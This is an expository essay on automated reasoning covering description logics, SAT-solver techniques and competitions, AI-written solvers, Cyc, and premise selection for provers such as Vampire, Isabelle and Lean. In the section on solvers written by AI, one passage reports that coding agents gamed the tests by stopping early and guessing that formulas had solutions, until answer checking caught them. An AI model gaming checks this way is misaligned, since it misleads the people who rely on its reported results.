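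The extra operator introduces reasoning by cases. Suppose that every friend of Ada's who has a pet is happy, and that every friend whose pets are all cats is happy. Then all her friends are happy, because those with pets meet the first condition, and those without pets meet the second, since they have no pet that is not a cat. Neither condition is enough alone, so comparing the descriptions part by part would miss the conclusion. With many such conditions, the number of combinations of cases can grow exponentially.

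Levesque and Brachman concluded that no language is best, because programs generally reason more slowly in languages that can express more. They advised anyone who writes axioms to keep this trade-off in mind.

Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected in 1991 that languages restricted in this way were too weak for the general use their designers intended. They also considered worst-case time a poor measure of a system's value, and wanted to judge systems by how useful their answers are, given the resources needed to get them. Some later evidence supports them. In 1998 Ian Horrocks's program FaCT classified a medical terminology of a few thousand concepts, using a language in which reasoning takes exponential time in the worst case.

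The best evidence for restriction also comes from medicine. Description logics, which grew out of work like Levesque and Brachman's, are languages for defining concepts. One of them, EL, has "and" and "some" but no "or", "not" or "all". In EL we can define pneumonia as an inflammation located in some lung, and a respiratory disease as a disease located in some respiratory organ. Given that inflammations are diseases and lungs are respiratory organs, a program can deduce that pneumonia is a respiratory disease.

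Franz Baader, Sebastian Brandt and Carsten Lutz showed in 2005 that reasoning in EL takes polynomial time, even with a large set of axioms. A program needs to draw only two kinds of conclusion: that every A is a B, or that every A has a certain relation to some B. With 1,000 concepts and ten relations, there are at most 11 million of these conclusions, and the program stops when it can add no more. Unlike the early provers, it doesn't build an endless series of nested terms such as mother(mother(Ada)). Adding "or" to EL makes the worst case exponential.

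SNOMED CT, a terminology that hospitals use to record diagnoses and treatments, has more than 350,000 concepts and uses little beyond EL. In 2011 a program called ELK classified a version with about 300,000 axioms, working out which concepts are special cases of which others, in roughly five seconds on an ordinary computer. Size alone therefore does not make a set of axioms unmanageable. But much of common sense needs the words that EL leaves out, such as the "or" in "the patient's infection is either viral or bacterial".

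### Is finding proofs inherently hard?

Dean and Naibo use the theorems to argue that artificial intelligence will not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions in mathematics. They treat the search for proofs as the general problem of deciding whether any given statement follows from the accepted axioms. That problem is undecidable, and even much narrower versions are intractable. Dean and Naibo present their case as an updated form of the argument Lighthill and Rabin made in the 1970s.

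They then examine three successes, which they describe as refined brute force. In 1996 William McCune's prover EQP settled the Robbins problem, a question from the 1930s about whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra. The crucial derivation has only 13 lines, but EQP needed eight days and 2.6 million attempts to rewrite formulas to find it, after weeks of failed runs with other settings. The other two cases are a solver's proof about colouring whole numbers and a search in which a language model suggested programs for building large sets of points.

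Dean and Naibo also point out that a program could settle each of these questions by finding one finite object, such as a derivation or a set of points. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is by contrast equivalent to a statement about all whole numbers. A search through the numbers could refute such a statement by finding an exception, but could never prove it. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that a proof is also a finite object that a program can look for, so this difference matters less than it first seems.

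Dean and Naibo themselves raise a more serious objection. The theorems concern arbitrary statements, but mathematicians choose which questions to ask, and those questions may be easier than the worst case. For example, there has long been a quick test for whether numbers of the form 2*ᵐ* − 1 are prime. They consider this an important issue but knew of no systematic attempt to address it.

In 2024 they knew of no high-profile open question that a computer had resolved, and they thought such a result might still be a long way off. Their examples included the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis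 in 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct.

The theorems still hold, and there will always be statements that no program can settle. But Dean and Naibo's conclusion about mathematical practice also depends on assuming that the questions people care about are roughly as hard as arbitrary ones, and that assumption has failed for two of their own examples.

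In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a single proof instead. He considers the shortest string of hints from which experts could reconstruct the proof in time *t*. If the string is *k* bits long, the difficulty is about 2*ᵏ* + *t*. Someone without the hints would have to try up to 2*ᵏ* strings, about a thousand for ten bits and a trillion for forty. On this measure, a proof becomes easier to find as experts learn more, even though the statement and the axioms stay the same.

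## How do SAT solvers handle formulas with millions of clauses?

A SAT solver takes a propositional formula and either finds true/false values that satisfy every clause or proves that no such values exist. The problem is NP-complete, so every known method is very slow on some formulas. Yet solvers routinely solve some formulas with millions of clauses, using a general method that contains no information about what the clauses describe. SAT solvers are therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that uniform deduction cannot scale.

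Other programs generate most very large formulas. Suppose engineers redesign a circuit and want to check that its outputs have not changed. A program translates both versions into clauses, three for each "and" gate, and adds the condition that the outputs differ for some input. If a solver proves that this formula has no solution, the circuits are equivalent. Checking how a circuit behaves over time requires a new copy of the clauses for each clock tick, so a circuit with 100,000 "and" gates needs 15 million clauses for 50 ticks. According to the organisers of the SAT Competition, an annual contest for solvers, many hardware and software checking problems that seemed completely out of reach a decade earlier are now routine.

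In one family of formulas from the 2023 competition, each formula has on average 11.7 million conditions and 53.6 million clauses (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*). A program that tried to combine every pair of clauses in a formula of that size would have about 1.4 quadrillion pairs to go through in its first round.

### Backtracking search

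Modern solvers descend from the 1962 program by Davis, Logemann and Loveland. That program sets a variable to true or false and then works out the consequences. Whenever a clause has only one condition left that could satisfy it, that condition must be met. If every condition in a clause fails, the program undoes its latest choice and tries the opposite value. When both values have failed, it goes back to the previous choice.

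This procedure, backtracking search, needs little memory, but it keeps no record of why an attempt failed. Suppose a host has six rules about guests:

1. Not Ben or Cleo. (Ben comes only if Cleo does.)
2. Not Dan or Eve. (Dan comes only if Eve does.)
3. Dan or Eve.
4. Not Ada or not Eve or Fay. (If Ada and Eve both come, so does Fay.)
5. Not Eve or not Fay. (Eve and Fay never come together.)
6. Ada or Ben.

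The program first chooses that Ada comes, then that Ben comes, which means Cleo must come too. Next it chooses that Dan comes, which means Eve must come. Clause 4 now requires Fay, but clause 5 excludes her. The program tries leaving Dan out, but clause 3 still requires Eve, which leads to the same conflict. It then leaves Ben out and reaches the conflict twice more, once with Dan and once without him. It reverses its choice about Ada only after these four failures.

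Ben had nothing to do with the problem. If 20 irrelevant guests took his place, the program could run into the same clash more than two million times.

### Learning from a conflict

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah's solver GRASP (1996) introduced the main remedy, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). When a solver of this kind meets a conflict, it derives a new clause that explains the failure. With the same rules and the same first choices, it proceeds as follows:

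1. **Conflict.** Ada, Ben and Dan are coming, and clause 5, "not Eve or not Fay", fails.
2. **Explanation.** Fay was coming because of clause 4, so the solver combines clauses 4 and 5 by resolution. The result is "not Ada or not Eve". Only one of its conditions, the one about Eve, depends on the latest choice, so the solver stops there.
3. **Storage.** The solver adds this result to the formula as clause 7.
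4. **Jump back.** The other condition in clause 7 depends on the first choice, Ada. The solver therefore undoes the choices of both Dan and Ben and returns to the point where it had chosen only Ada. Clause 7 now excludes Eve.
5. **Second conflict.** Without Eve, clause 2 excludes Dan, and then clause 3 fails. Combining clauses 2 and 3 gives clause 8, "Eve". This depends on no choice at all, so the solver returns to the start.
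6. **Solution.** Eve comes. Clause 5 excludes Fay, clause 7 excludes Ada, clause 6 brings Ben and clause 1 brings Cleo. Dan can come or stay at home.

The solver met two conflicts instead of four, and 20 irrelevant guests would not have added any.

Clauses 7 and 8 are lemmas that the solver derived by resolution, the rule that had produced too many clauses for the provers of the 1960s to handle. Those provers combined clauses because they matched, whereas a clause-learning solver combines only clauses that have just taken part in a conflict, so it never tries most of the quadrillion pairs. If the formula has no solution, the solver eventually derives a contradiction that doesn't depend on any of its choices, and the list of learned clauses serves as a proof that no solution exists.

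In 2001, a group at Princeton University published Chaff, a solver that made each step much faster. Solvers spend most of their time working out the consequences of their choices, and Chaff sped this up by watching just two conditions in each clause. Until one of them fails, the clause can have no new consequences, so the solver can ignore it, however long it is. Chaff also scored each condition by how often it appeared in recently learned clauses, and chose next from those with the highest scores. This concentrates the search on the part of the formula where choices have recently led to contradictions.

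### Why solvers delete most of what they learn

A solver that meets 2,000 conflicts a second learns more than seven million clauses in an hour, and checking them all slows it down. The utility problem and the storage problem therefore both recur in a program that reasons only with clauses.

Solvers therefore score their learned clauses and regularly delete a large share of them. Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon's solver Glucose (2009) introduced an influential score, the literal block distance, which counts the different choices behind a clause's conditions. In "not Ada or not Eve", the condition about Ada goes back to the first choice and the one about Eve to the third, so the score is 2. A clause with ten conditions that all go back to two choices also scores 2, and Glucose ranks it above a clause with five conditions from five choices. Conditions that followed from the same choice once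 will probably do so again, so the longer clause may soon have only one condition left open, which is when a clause becomes useful.

Deleting learned clauses is safe because they all follow from the original formula. At worst, the solver has to derive one again. A program with a large store of common sense has a harder problem. If it deletes the fact that pens can be enclosures, it may be unable to recover that fact. Deletion is therefore safe for stored conclusions but not for stored axioms.

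These heuristics use only information about the search, namely which conditions have caused conflicts lately and how many choices lie behind a clause, and none about guests, circuits or any other subject. They belong to what Minsky and Papert called the "power" strategy, which they suspected was a diversion. SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), a notice from a research group in Karlsruhe, describes the winner of that year's parallel contest as "closer to a uniform parallel CDCL procedure, powered by clause sharing". The winner runs many copies of one solver, which search the same formula and share useful learned clauses.

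Minsky and Papert's point about carefully prepared data still applies. Someone has to translate each problem into a finite propositional formula before a SAT solver can solve it, and a poor translation can make an easy problem hard.

### What the competitions show

At the 2025 SAT Competition, 26 sequential solvers, which run on a single processor core, attempted 400 formulas. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues report in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (2025) that the winner solved 327 of them, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula.

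| 2026 contest | Processor cores | Seconds allowed per formula | Formulas solved by the top entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 | 301 |

The sequential total is lower than in 2025, but the formulas change every year, so solvers did not necessarily get worse. Comparing the rows is more informative. The cloud contest allowed 32 times as much computing per formula as the sequential one, yet its top entry solved only 9 per cent more formulas. The entries used different programs, and an answer in 200 seconds instead of 5,000 is valuable in itself. But Lighthill would have recognised the pattern, in which much more computing solves only a few more problems.

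Better methods have helped more, although specialists disagree about how much. Marques-Silva and Sakallah, who created GRASP, have both argued that there has been no major breakthrough in performance for nearly two decades. Armin Biere, who has written several leading solvers, disputes this. He ran 25 past competition winners on the same hardware to remove the effect of faster computers, and concluded that solvers are still getting faster.

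The answers are also unusually trustworthy. Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a solver must supply values that satisfy the formula or, in the main contest, a proof that none exist, and a single wrong answer disqualifies it.

### Splitting a problem into a million cases

The number of clauses is a poor guide to difficulty. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) worked on a formula that had only 14,672 clauses but took about 35,000 hours of processor time.

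A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Each triple gives two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue. Heule and colleagues proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. After simplification, the formula for the numbers up to 7,825 had 3,745 true-or-false variables, and the number of ways to set them has 1,128 digits.

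They used cube-and-conquer, a method that starts by dividing the problem into cases. A first solver chooses where to divide by colouring a number red, working out the consequences and measuring how far they restrict the rest of the formula. It then does the same for blue. It gives priority to numbers for which both colours greatly restrict the formula, because both resulting cases are then much easier than the original.

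The program stopped dividing a case when it contained about 3,000 clauses with two conditions. This produced about a million cases, some after 12 choices and others after as many as 49. Making 20 choices in every case would have produced about as many, but splitting evenly tends to work badly on hard problems. The program then divided each of the million cases again, making billions of smaller cases in all. A clause-learning solver worked through these in groups, keeping what it learned in one for use in the next.

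The million cases are independent, so 800 processor cores could share them and finish in about two days. On five randomly chosen cases, dividing them further was 1.1 to 6 times as fast as using clause learning alone.

General heuristics were not quite enough for the Pythagorean triples formula. Heule and colleagues estimated that solving it would take 300,000 hours with the standard settings for choosing where to split. They cut the time by almost nine-tenths by adjusting the settings for this formula. They had to find the new settings by experiment, although the settings contain no theorem about Pythagorean triples.

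Every valid colouring of the numbers from 1 to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour and 625 and 7,800 the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so neither colour is left for 7,825. It took the whole search to establish that every valid colouring has this pattern.

The full proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues say that, to a human, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information", and they leave open whether a readable one exists. But machines can check the 200-terabyte proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check of the result, by a program that had been formally proved correct. This check took 2,608 days of processor time for the million cases.

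In *Schur Number Five* (2017), Heule proved that five colours are enough to colour the whole numbers from 1 to 160, but not to 161, without giving two numbers and their sum the same colour. The two numbers may be equal. With two colours, the limit is 4. The only pattern that reaches 4 gives 1 and 4 one colour and 2 and 3 the other, so 5 can take neither colour, because it is both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The compressed proof for five colours takes up more than two petabytes, compared with 14 terabytes for the compressed Pythagorean proof.

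In 2024 Heule and Manfred Scheucher settled a question in geometry by using case-splitting to prove that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them in a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. But Schur's problem with six colours remains open. Heule thought it might be beyond any computational method, and *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number* (2026) shows only that the answer is at least 537. Proving a lower bound requires just one successful colouring, whereas proving the exact value also requires showing that every longer colouring fails.

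### Formulas that remain hard

Clause learning derives every new clause by resolution, so Haken's theorem about pigeonhole formulas applies to it unless the solver adds another kind of reasoning, such as symmetry breaking. Swapping two pigeons leaves the formula unchanged, so a solver can add clauses that fix their order and rule out arrangements that differ only in which pigeon is which. This makes pigeonhole formulas far easier to solve. The winner of the 2026 sequential contest combines symmetry breaking with clause learning.

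Parity formulas cause similar trouble. Each rule in such a formula requires the number of true conditions in some group to be odd or to be even. A solver that relies on clause learning sometimes needs an exponentially long proof to show that the rules conflict, but a program that treats them as equations can solve them quickly by elimination, as in school algebra.

Random formulas have no such hidden structure. When each clause contains three randomly chosen variables, a large formula almost always has a solution if it has fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost never has one above that ratio. The hardest formulas lie near this threshold, where proving that a formula has no solution is difficult even with several hundred variables. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas without solutions typically need exponentially long resolution proofs.

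Nobody fully understands why formulas from industry, which can be ten thousand times as large, are often much easier. Their variables tend to form communities, groups that share many clauses internally and few with the rest. A circuit built from separate modules would produce this pattern, and a solver might deal with one module at a time. But Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed in 2016 that random formulas with strong communities can still require exponentially long resolution proofs. Community structure therefore can't be the whole explanation. Nobody can reliably predict from a new formula's size and origin whether a solver will finish.

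### Solvers written by AI

Since 2025, language models have been used for some of the work of improving solvers. Sun and colleagues had a model rewrite seven of the heuristics in a simple solver, including those that score conditions and decide when to restart the search. They kept the changes that made the solver faster on a given type of formula. On average, the resulting solver's running time, with each failure counted as twice the time limit, was more than 30 per cent lower than that of each of two leading solvers. On one type of puzzle, however, it did much worse than an ordinary solver with two preliminary steps switched off.

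Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave AI agents five whole solvers from the 2024 competition to revise. After 70 rounds of changes tested on the 2024 formulas, the best version solved 347 of the 2025 formulas. The official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same machines. In early trials without strict rules, the agents tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that a formula had a solution. A solver's answers can be checked, and checking every one caught these shortcuts.

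The most radical approach is to give up generality and write a separate solver for each family of formulas. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had a coding agent do this for 189 families, at an average cost of $37 per solver. They compared each solver with whichever of four recent competition winners had done best on sample formulas from its family. The specialized solvers were faster on 121 families, and about five times as fast on average, including the time to check their answers. A solver assembled from more than a hundred earlier specialized solvers ranked first in the 2026 competition on formulas that have solutions.

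Many specialist solvers were fast because they recovered the original problem from its clauses. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves by counting that there are too many rooks for the rows. The specialist for a family of parity formulas was about 323,000 times as fast as the best general solver. These results support the "knowledge" strategy, but the agent worked out the relevant knowledge from sample formulas and its training, without interviewing an expert.

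The specialized solvers also share DENDRAL's weakness. Most reject formulas from other families, and one did 10,000 times worse than a general solver because of a single test formula with its conditions renamed and its clauses reordered. When Green and colleagues put specialized solvers into five real systems, only two outperformed the existing tools on new tasks. General solvers also did at least as well on the other 68 families. The leading parallel solver of 2026 is still general. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues state in *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (2026) that they did not use AI to tune their code.

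## How does a prover find the axioms it needs in a very large store?

The millions of clauses that a SAT solver handles usually all describe one circuit or puzzle, but in a large store of general knowledge, almost everything is irrelevant to any given question. This is why Minsky wanted programs to know when not to use a fact. Since the 1980s, people have built stores of thousands to millions of axioms and measured how well programs find the few relevant ones.

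### Cyc

Cyc is the longest-running attempt to write down common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984, and Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reported about a million handwritten axioms after 100 person-years of work. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, reported tens of millions of assertions after 2,000 person-years.

To decide what to enter, Cyc's staff looked at ordinary sentences and asked what a reader must already know. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", we know whose head is wet because horses have heads and barns do not. The staff then generalised such facts as far as they could, in this case to "animals have heads". Generalising can greatly reduce the number of rules needed. For the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, Cyc would have needed roughly a hundred million rules such as "no moose is a mouse". The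 staff instead entered a standard biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one includes the other.

Cyc started with frames and if-then rules, much as Minsky had recommended. Its builders found that frames and rules could not express many things people say, such as what one government wants another to worry about. By the late 1980s they had moved to CycL, a logical language that includes first-order logic and allows statements about other statements.

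Cyc's developers divided its store into contexts called microtheories. There are about 10,000 named ones, for subjects, periods, places and people's beliefs. The assertions in a context share its assumptions, so an assertion in the context for 2023 does not have to mention the year. Contexts also limit the effects of contradictions. Cyc can name several Jedi in its *Star Wars* context and answer that there are none in the real world, without the conflict allowing it to prove every statement. Within a context, most assertions hold only by default. Cyc collects arguments for and against an answer and usually gives more weight to the more specific ones, so a fact about most residents of a town outweighs a fact about most people in the country.

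### The prover that Cycorp switched off

Lenat's company, Cycorp, separated Cyc's knowledge from its reasoning methods, as McCarthy and Hayes had suggested. Cycorp states each fact once in logic, using the language CycL. A second layer stores many of the same facts in other forms, each suited to a special-purpose reasoner. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

One of Cyc's reasoners deals with relations such as "is located in", which pass along a chain. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, an ordinary prover might have to go through dozens of links. Cyc works out in advance every pair in which one place is in the other, then looks up the answer in one step. This takes more storage, since a chain of 30 places has 29 direct links but 435 pairs. But the prover no longer needs the axiom "if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z", which produced most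 of the useless clauses in the search for the keys. Other reasoners solve sets of linear equations or balance chemical equations.

Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which it called only when every other reasoner had failed. Lenat wrote in a footnote that more than a million of these calls in a row had timed out. Around 2013, Cycorp "quietly turned the general theorem prover off". The only effect he reported was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

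Few results support Minsky and Papert's prediction of an "exponential stop" more directly than the prover's million failures in Cyc, and these were reported by people who had good reason to want it to work. But the prover received only the questions that the faster reasoners could not answer, and many of those may have had no answer in the store, and so no proof to find. The failures show that the prover was useless as a last resort in Cyc, but they are weaker evidence about how it would have done on ordinary questions.

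Cyc's other reasoners still perform deduction on facts stated in logic, but control now comes from human experts. When Cyc is too slow in a new application, Cycorp's staff show experts its chain of reasoning and ask how they avoid such a long route. The answer often becomes a new reasoner. This is heuristic knowledge in Lighthill's narrow sense, and the company collects it much as the DENDRAL group questioned chemists.

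Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps within seconds, but admit that its knowledge is often not broad enough and its reasoning not fast enough. Outsiders have been much less impressed. Yuxi Liu (2025), in *Cyc*, says the project cost $200 million and produced about 30 million rules, and concludes that it failed and showed no evidence of general intelligence. The project took 2,000 person-years, or about eight minutes of work per rule. Liu adds that Cyc never took part in public benchmarks and that its known commercial uses relied on standard methods. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Cyc's aims, calls its reception outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system is closed.

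In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Wolfram thinks Lenat's Cyc project showed that logic alone is not enough of a framework. But Cyc could have fallen short because it lacked the right facts, because it could not find them, or because common sense takes more than facts. Without public tests, nobody outside Cycorp can tell how much each mattered.

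### Selecting axioms before the search

Other researchers tested ordinary first-order provers on part of Cyc's store. *Sine Qua Non for Large Theory Reasoning* (Hoder and Voronkov, 2011) describes test problems from OpenCyc, a public version of Cyc, with more than three million axioms each. Every problem has a proof that uses fewer than 20 of them. Any modern prover finds that proof almost at once when given only the axioms it uses, so the difficulty lies in selecting those axioms from the millions available.

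Premise selection is the attempt to choose the needed axioms before the proof search begins. As early as 1980, *An Efficient Relevance Criterion for Mechanical Theorem Proving* proposed ways to pick out the relevant part of a store with tens or hundreds of thousands of clauses, far more than anyone then had.

The obvious method starts with the symbols in the goal, meaning its names and relations. The program selects every axiom that contains one of these symbols, adds the other symbols in those axioms to its list, and repeats. In practice this selects nearly every axiom, because some symbols are too common. For example, once "is in" is on the list, the program selects every axiom that says one thing is in another.

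Kryštof Hoder's method, SInE, avoids this by letting a symbol pull in an axiom only if no other symbol in that axiom appears in fewer axioms across the whole store. The rationale is that people tend to define special terms using more general ones, so an axiom that mentions both "keys" and "is in" is probably about keys.

Here is a store of eight axioms, with the symbols that can pull in each one:

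| Axiom | Pulled in by |
|---|---|
| 1. If x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. | is in |
| 2. The keys are in the coat. | keys |
| 3. The coat is in the hall. | coat, hall |
| 4. The hall is in the house. | hall |
| 5. The spoon is in the drawer. | spoon |
| 6. The drawer is in the kitchen. | drawer, kitchen |
| 7. The kitchen is in the house. | kitchen |
| 8. The bath is in the house. | bath |

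"Is in" occurs in all eight axioms, "house" in three, and "coat", "hall", "drawer" and "kitchen" in two each. "Keys", "spoon" and "bath" occur once. The goal is to prove that the keys are in the house, so the program starts with "keys", "is in" and "house":

1. "Is in" pulls in axiom 1 and "keys" pulls in axiom 2. "House" pulls in nothing, because each axiom about the house contains something rarer. Axiom 2 adds the symbol "coat".
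2. "Coat" pulls in axiom 3, which adds "hall".
3. "Hall" pulls in axiom 4. This adds no new symbol, so the selection ends.

The program has chosen exactly the four axioms the proof needs. The set-of-support strategy also works outward from the goal, but after two steps it had included the facts about the neighbour's spoon.

The method is also fragile. Suppose we add a ninth axiom, "The gloves are in the coat". "Coat" now occurs in three axioms and "hall" in two, so SInE no longer uses "coat" to select axiom 3. The selection stops after axioms 1 and 2, and the prover cannot prove where the keys are. Minsky had complained that in logic a new axiom can never remove an old conclusion. With SInE it can, but here the new axiom is true and irrelevant to the question, so it gives no reason to drop the conclusion.

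Hoder and Voronkov give a similar example about types of beer, and their remedy is a setting called tolerance. With a tolerance of 1.5, a symbol can pull in an axiom if it occurs at most 1.5 times as often as the rarest symbol in that axiom. "Coat" then pulls in axiom 3 again. But "house" now pulls in axioms 4 and 7, and axiom 7 leads to axiom 6. The program therefore selects six of the nine axioms, two of them useless. The user can also limit the number of steps.

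These settings greatly affect the number of axioms selected from a large store. The next table shows the average number that Hoder and Voronkov selected per problem from SUMO (another store of general concepts), Cyc, and Mizar (a library of formal mathematics).

| Store | Axioms available | Selected in one step | Selected with no step limit | No step limit, tolerance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 298,420 | 12 | 1,116 | 26,959 |
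| Cyc | about 3.3 million | 29 | 36,356 | 1,310,965 |
| Mizar | 44,925 | 4,903 | 8,047 | 28,353 |

Selection works least well on Mizar, where a typical goal contains so many symbols that it immediately selects thousands of axioms. No single setting suits every problem. The prover Vampire could solve 39 of the harder Mizar problems only with one particular step limit.

SInE is fast because it counts the symbols in each store only once and keeps an index of which symbols select which axioms. After that, the time a selection takes depends on how many axioms it selects, not on the size of the store. Lighthill had called a set of axioms inconvenient for access, and an index removes that inconvenience as far as lookup speed is concerned.

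Vampire benefited more on larger problems. The next table gives problem size in atoms, which are simple statements such as "the keys are in the coat".

| Atoms in the problem | Solved with selection | Solved without selection |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 | 657 | 478 |
| At least 80,000 | 370 | 186 |
| At least 640,000 | 100 | 50 |
| At least 1,280,000 | 50 | 0 |

Selection sometimes discards an axiom that the proof needs. Without selection, Vampire solved 64 problems in the first row that it did not solve with it, but only three such problems among those with at least 80,000 atoms. In a 2009 contest for provers with large sets of axioms, the four entrants that used SInE took the first four places and solved between 35 and 69 of the 100 problems. The best entrant without SInE solved 18.

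### Sledgehammer

Premise selection became an everyday tool through Isabelle, a proof assistant. The user of a proof assistant writes a proof in small steps, and the computer checks each one. To skip the details of a step, an Isabelle user can call Sledgehammer, which sends the step to outside provers with facts selected from Isabelle's library. If a prover succeeds, Isabelle rebuilds the proof from the facts that the prover used, so a mistake in the prover cannot make Isabelle accept a false theorem.

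The first results were poor. In *Lightweight Relevance Filtering for Machine-Generated Resolution Problems*, Meng and Paulson (2007) tested leading provers on 285 problems, most with well over a thousand clauses, and the success rate seldom exceeded 60 per cent in 50 seconds. They found that even 50 extra clauses at the start do harm. They had assumed otherwise because a prover produces hundreds of thousands of clauses during its search.

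Their filter scores each clause, essentially by the share of its symbols that already count as relevant. In an early version, a clause needed a score of at least 0.6 in the first round, so a clause with four symbols had to share at least three with the goal. The symbols of the accepted clauses then counted as relevant too. The required score rose to about 0.77 in the second round and 0.86 in the third, to keep the selection close to the goal. A refinement gives relevant symbols more weight if they are rare.

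With a pass mark of 0.6, the average problem shrank from 909 clauses to 142, not counting routine clauses about types, and Vampire's success rate peaked. A stricter pass mark removed too many necessary clauses. Even with good settings, about 8 per cent of the filtered problems lacked a clause that a known proof had used. Meng and Paulson accepted this loss because the provers solved more problems overall.

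The filter worked well enough for Isabelle's whole library of about 7,000 theorems to be available at every step, so users no longer had to choose facts themselves. This is a small part of what McCarthy had wanted for the users of his advice taker. With a library this large, all three provers tested needed the filter. Even after 300 seconds, Vampire had solved nine percentage points more of the problems with the filter than without it. The developer of another prover, E, had added a search heuristic that favoured symbols from the goal. This heuristic nearly matched the filter on the smaller problems, but with the whole library E also did much better when the filter ran first.

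SInE and this filter both count symbols in the same way whether the axioms are about security protocols or beer, and neither contains knowledge about any subject. Their success is therefore good evidence against Lighthill's view that programs succeed only when people add their experience of the particular type of problem. People still help by writing libraries in which special terms build on general ones, because that structure makes a rare symbol informative. Meng and Paulson also listed by hand 128 theorems that the filter should never select and one that it should always include.

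Minsky's proposal to group facts by situation has less support. Meng and Paulson tried slightly favoring theorems from the same part of the library as those already selected, which helped one prover and made two others worse.

### Learning which lemmas are useful

A library of proofs also records which lemmas people used to prove each theorem, and a program can learn from this record. MaSh, published in 2013, did this for Sledgehammer with traditional machine learning. Magnushammer, published in 2024, used a language model to choose facts for Isabelle.

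The largest recent experiments use Mathlib, the mathematical library of the proof assistant Lean. A new proof can use any earlier theorem as if it were an axiom. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) gives totals of 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions for August 2026, many of them generated automatically. Rothgang's earlier talk, *Growing mathlib*, gave 230,000 theorems and 116,000 definitions.

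A given proof needs hardly any of the axioms in a very large store. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) traced 8.4 million links between items in the Mathlib library and found that developers typically use 1.6 per cent of the material they import. About half of the links cross between the named groups into which people have sorted the library, so a program that searched only the group for its subject would miss a lot.

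*Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool like Sledgehammer for Lean. Its selector is a small language model that turns each statement into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space. Each training example combines a goal with a lemma from its proof and other lemmas that the proof does not use. The model learns to place the goal near the lemma from its proof and far from the others. For a new goal, the selector picks the nearest lemmas, usually in about a second.

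The training data came from the proofs of 206,005 theorems, and the selector could choose from 265,348 premises. Zhu and colleagues set aside 500 random theorems for testing and gave the tool 300 seconds for each. The tool passed 16 premises to an outside prover and tried up to 32 directly as rules. A theorem is listed as proved in the table if any of four versions of the tool proved it.

| Source of premises | Share of the human proof's premises among the first 32 | Theorems proved |
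|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.9% |
| Meng and Paulson's filter, adapted to Lean | 42.1% | 27.5% |
| Learned selector | 72.7% | 33.3% |
| Learned selector or the adapted filter | – | 37.6% |
| The human proof's own premises | 100% | 43.0% |

Selection doubled the share of theorems the tool could prove. With the learned selector, the tool proved about three-quarters as many theorems as it did when given the premises from the human proof. The two selectors together did better than either alone, so counting symbols finds some lemmas that the language model does not find.

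The bottom row shows that the tool failed on 57 per cent of the theorems even when it was given only the right premises. Better retrieval would not have helped with these theorems. Some could not be translated for the outside prover, and others needed induction or arithmetic, which the tool's components do not handle.

The learned selector found far more of the right premises than the older filter but raised the share of theorems proved by only about six percentage points. One likely reason is that a proof can fail if a single lemma is missing. If a selector has a 73 per cent chance of finding each lemma, independently of the others, it has only a 28 per cent chance of finding all the lemmas for a proof that needs four.

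A random test from the same library is also fairly easy for a selector, because its training data may include proofs of closely related theorems. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried six Lean projects outside Mathlib. The main version of their tool proved 14.9 per cent of the theorems without premises, 20.7 per cent with the learned selector and 26.1 per cent with the premises used in the human proof. The gain is smaller, but the lemmas available to the selector were not in its training data.

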